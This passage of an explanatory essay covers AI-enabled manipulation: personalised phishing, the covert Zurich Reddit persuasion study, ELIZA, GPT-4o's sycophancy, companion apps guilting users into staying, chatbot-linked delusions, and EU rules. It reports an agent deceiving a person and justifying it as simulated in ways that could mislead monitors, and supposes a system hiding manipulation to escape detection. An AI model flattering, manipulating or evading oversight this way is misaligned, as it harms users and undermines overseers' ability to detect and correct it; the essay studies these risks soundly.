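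Nobody has measured whether 5% is realistic. The true figure would depend on what the agent asked for and what its targets stood to lose, and the experiments on political opinions are a poor guide to either.

### People who use AI to manipulate others

Long before AI, fraudsters sent the same letter to thousands of strangers, counting on a small fraction to fall for it. A letter written for one person works better but used to take time, so they had to choose between a convincing message and a large number of targets. A language model can write individual letters quickly, which removes much of the need to choose.

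In 2024 Fred Heiding and colleagues sent simulated phishing emails, which try to get people to click on a dangerous link, to 101 volunteers. For one group, an AI system searched the web for information about each person and wrote a message to suit them. 54% of that group clicked, the same proportion as for emails written by human experts. An ordinary mass-produced email got 12% to click. The groups were small, and a click is a much smaller concession than handing over money, but the AI matched the experts with very little human labour.

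Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on Reddit users without telling them. Over several months, their AI accounts posted more than 1,700 comments in a forum where members invite others to change their views. Some accounts posed as people with relevant experience, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. After the forum's moderators made this public in April 2025, the researchers decided not to publish. Their draft had claimed that the AI changed people's minds several times as often as human commenters did. That figure is hard to check without a published study, but the false identities show how easily a person can direct a model to deceive.

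In cases like these, the model's own goals hardly matter. A perfectly obedient system would be the most useful to a swindler, so protecting the victim takes a system that refuses some orders.

### What ELIZA's users saw in it

Weizenbaum's program ELIZA searched the user's sentence for a keyword and applied a rule to turn it into a reply. It had no goals, and nobody used it to manipulate anyone. In its best-known script, DOCTOR, it imitated a psychotherapist. Someone who typed that they were unhappy might get back a question about being unhappy. If no keyword matched, the program used a stock phrase, such as a request to go on. Some therapists reflect their patients' words this way, so the program could seem sensible without any knowledge of the world.

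In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with ELIZA, even though she had watched him work on the program for months and knew what it was. He was also alarmed that some psychiatrists thought such a program could grow into an automatic form of treatment. The tendency to credit a machine with understanding became known as the *ELIZA effect*.

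Modern chatbots give people far better reasons than ELIZA did to judge that a machine is conscious, whether or not it is. Heylighen notes that even Richard Dawkins, an evolutionary theorist known for his scepticism, seems to have become convinced that his Claude chatbot is conscious. ELIZA shows that a conversation can strongly affect someone even if the machine has no skill, because the user supplies most of the meaning.

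### Chatbots that agree too much

Unlike ELIZA, today's assistants are trained with rewards for replies people like, and people tend to like agreement. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because it had made the model too flattering. Users posted examples of the chatbot praising absurd business plans and applauding people who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery. The update had done well in automatic tests, and users in a trial had liked it. OpenAI released it even though some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

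Experiments suggest that flattery can affect behaviour as well as mood. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. They also ran experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real quarrel from their own lives. Those who talked to a sycophantic AI became more convinced they were in the right and less willing to make up. They also rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again. Developers who follow users' ratings therefore have a reason to keep their models sycophantic.

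Agreement is evidence for an idea only if it depends on whether the idea is good. Suppose an idea has a 10% chance of being good, and an honest adviser endorses 90% of good ideas and 30% of bad ones. An endorsement triples the odds that the idea is good, from 1:9 to 1:3, which raises the chance to 25%. Endorsements from five such advisers, judging independently, would raise it to 96%. But if a sycophantic chatbot endorses 90% of all ideas, its endorsement gives no information, and the chance stays at 10% however often the user asks. A user who treats five endorsements from the chatbot as if they came from five honest advisers will be 96% sure of an idea that has only a 10% chance of being good.

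### Dependence

The evidence that chatbots make people dependent is weaker. In a four-week experiment in 2025, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text or voice and to talk about different kinds of topics. The participants who used it most were lonelier at the end, more dependent on it and less sociable. But they had chosen how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. A comparison group that went without a chatbot would have helped to show whether the use caused the loneliness or the reverse, but the experiment didn't have one.

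Developers' figures suggest that emotional use is uncommon but involves many people. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that 2.9% of conversations with Claude sought emotional support or personal advice, and that companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 1.2 million of 800 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. These figures rely on the companies' own classifications of what people typed, and an attached user is not necessarily worse off.

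Some products seem to encourage dependence more actively. In 2025 Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined how popular companion apps, which offer an artificial friend or partner, responded when users said goodbye. More than a third of the replies used tactics such as guilt or hints that the user was about to miss something. In experiments, such replies kept people in the conversation longer. The developers may have designed this behaviour, or training may have reinforced it because it kept users talking, but the effect on users is much the same either way.

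### Delusions

The most serious reports concern people who lost touch with reality during long conversations with a chatbot. In 2025 the psychiatrist Joseph Pierre and colleagues described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. The chatbot assured her that she was not crazy. She was also short of sleep and taking a prescribed stimulant, each of which can contribute to psychosis. In Denmark, a team led by Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched the records of about 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 whose chatbot use appeared to have harmed them, most often by making delusions worse. The true number could be higher, because staff do not routinely ask about chatbots, or lower, because the records do not prove that the chatbot caused the harm.

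OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is 560,000 people out of 800 million, or about one in 1,400. Schizophrenia alone is more common than that, affecting about one person in 300 worldwide. The estimate is therefore evidence that many people in crisis talk to ChatGPT, but not that ChatGPT caused the crisis.

Psychotic disorders begin in about 27 people per 100,000 each year, so among 800 million chatbot users, about 216,000 would develop one each year even if chatbots had no effect. Doctors would find long chatbot conversations in many of these patients' recent histories. If chatbots raised the risk by a tenth, there would be about 21,600 additional cases a year. That would be a great deal of suffering, but nobody could pick out the additional patients from case reports. Staying up all night talking to a chatbot can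 be an early symptom of mania as well as a cause of lost sleep.

Researchers cannot ethically try to make people psychotic, so they test how chatbots respond to simulated delusions. Joshua Au Yeung and colleagues (2025) gave eight models scripted conversations in which an imaginary user became steadily more deluded. The models tended to go along with the delusions, and they suggested help or caution in only about a third of the turns that called for it. This is good evidence for a way chatbots could worsen delusions, but the effect could be large for a few vulnerable people and almost absent for everybody else. To find out, researchers would need to follow users over time and record how ill they were before they started using chatbots.

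In a January 2026 study, researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere had an AI classify 1.5 million real conversations with Claude. The study found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in about one in 1,300. Users tended to rate the potentially harmful conversations more highly than others, so they are less likely to report this problem while it is happening than they are to report most product faults.

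### Rules on manipulation

In their safety frameworks, AI companies set out which abilities they consider potentially catastrophic and what they will do if a model has them. They disagree about whether to include persuasion. OpenAI listed it among four main risks in 2023 but removed it in April 2025, saying it would deal with persuasion through its usage policies and by investigating misuse. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic acknowledged the risk but left it out of its commitments, saying too little was known about it.

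European Union law is broader in one respect. Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only when the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. It applies whether this is the technique's objective or only its effect and, according to the Act's preamble, even if nobody intended the harm. A related ban protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation. Companies that break these rules face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

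The EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose models, published in July 2025, also lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must always assess. OpenAI signed the code, so in Europe it must assess a risk that it had dropped from its own framework three months earlier.

It is less clear how the ban would apply to sycophancy. A chatbot that flatters a user into keeping up a quarrel may impair their judgement, but a regulator might not consider the flattery purposeful or the harm significant. If a chatbot encourages delusions, the harm could plainly be significant, but the regulator would still have to show that the chatbot caused it or was reasonably likely to, and the causal evidence is weak. The frameworks fit such cases even less well because they concentrate on severe harm, whereas flattery does a little harm in each of a very large number of conversations.

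### Can influence be dangerous on its own?

Influence can do harm without a harmful aim. The agent that deceived Demir was trying to solve a puzzle, and GPT-4o had no plan behind its flattery. A task determined what the agent wrote, and a rating determined what GPT-4o wrote, rather than the interests of the person in the conversation. So even a system without evolved drives needs some restraint.

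A system also doesn't need to be opaque to cause harm. A swindler using a chatbot may understand exactly why it writes what it does, while the victim sees only the messages. OpenAI found out that GPT-4o flattered people without having to read its internal activity, because testers had noticed something wrong and users soon found the rest of the problem. Being able to read a system's internal activity helps only if the person reading it can and will act on what they find.

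Readable reasoning can be misleading. Mythos 5 often wrote that its targets were simulated, and a hurried monitor might have accepted that as an honest mistake. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such invalid justifications could make monitoring harder. They recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model has reasoned that nothing was real.

Still, opacity and harmful aims make the danger considerably greater. A chatbot's flattery shows up in ordinary conversations, so its developer can notice and correct it. A system that manipulated people towards a hidden goal would have a reason to limit the manipulation to moments that mattered for that goal and to behave well the rest of the time. There is no good evidence that any current system does this, but the methods that caught GPT-4o's flattery would be much less likely to detect such manipulation.

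Even an honest and well-meaning system could cause trouble if enough people relied on it. Suppose doctors and an AI each give wrong advice on 5% of questions. A patient who consults two doctors whose mistakes are independent will get wrong advice from both only 0.25% of the time. If both doctors take their answer from the same AI, the figure is 5%, and the second opinion makes the patient more confident without catching any mistakes.
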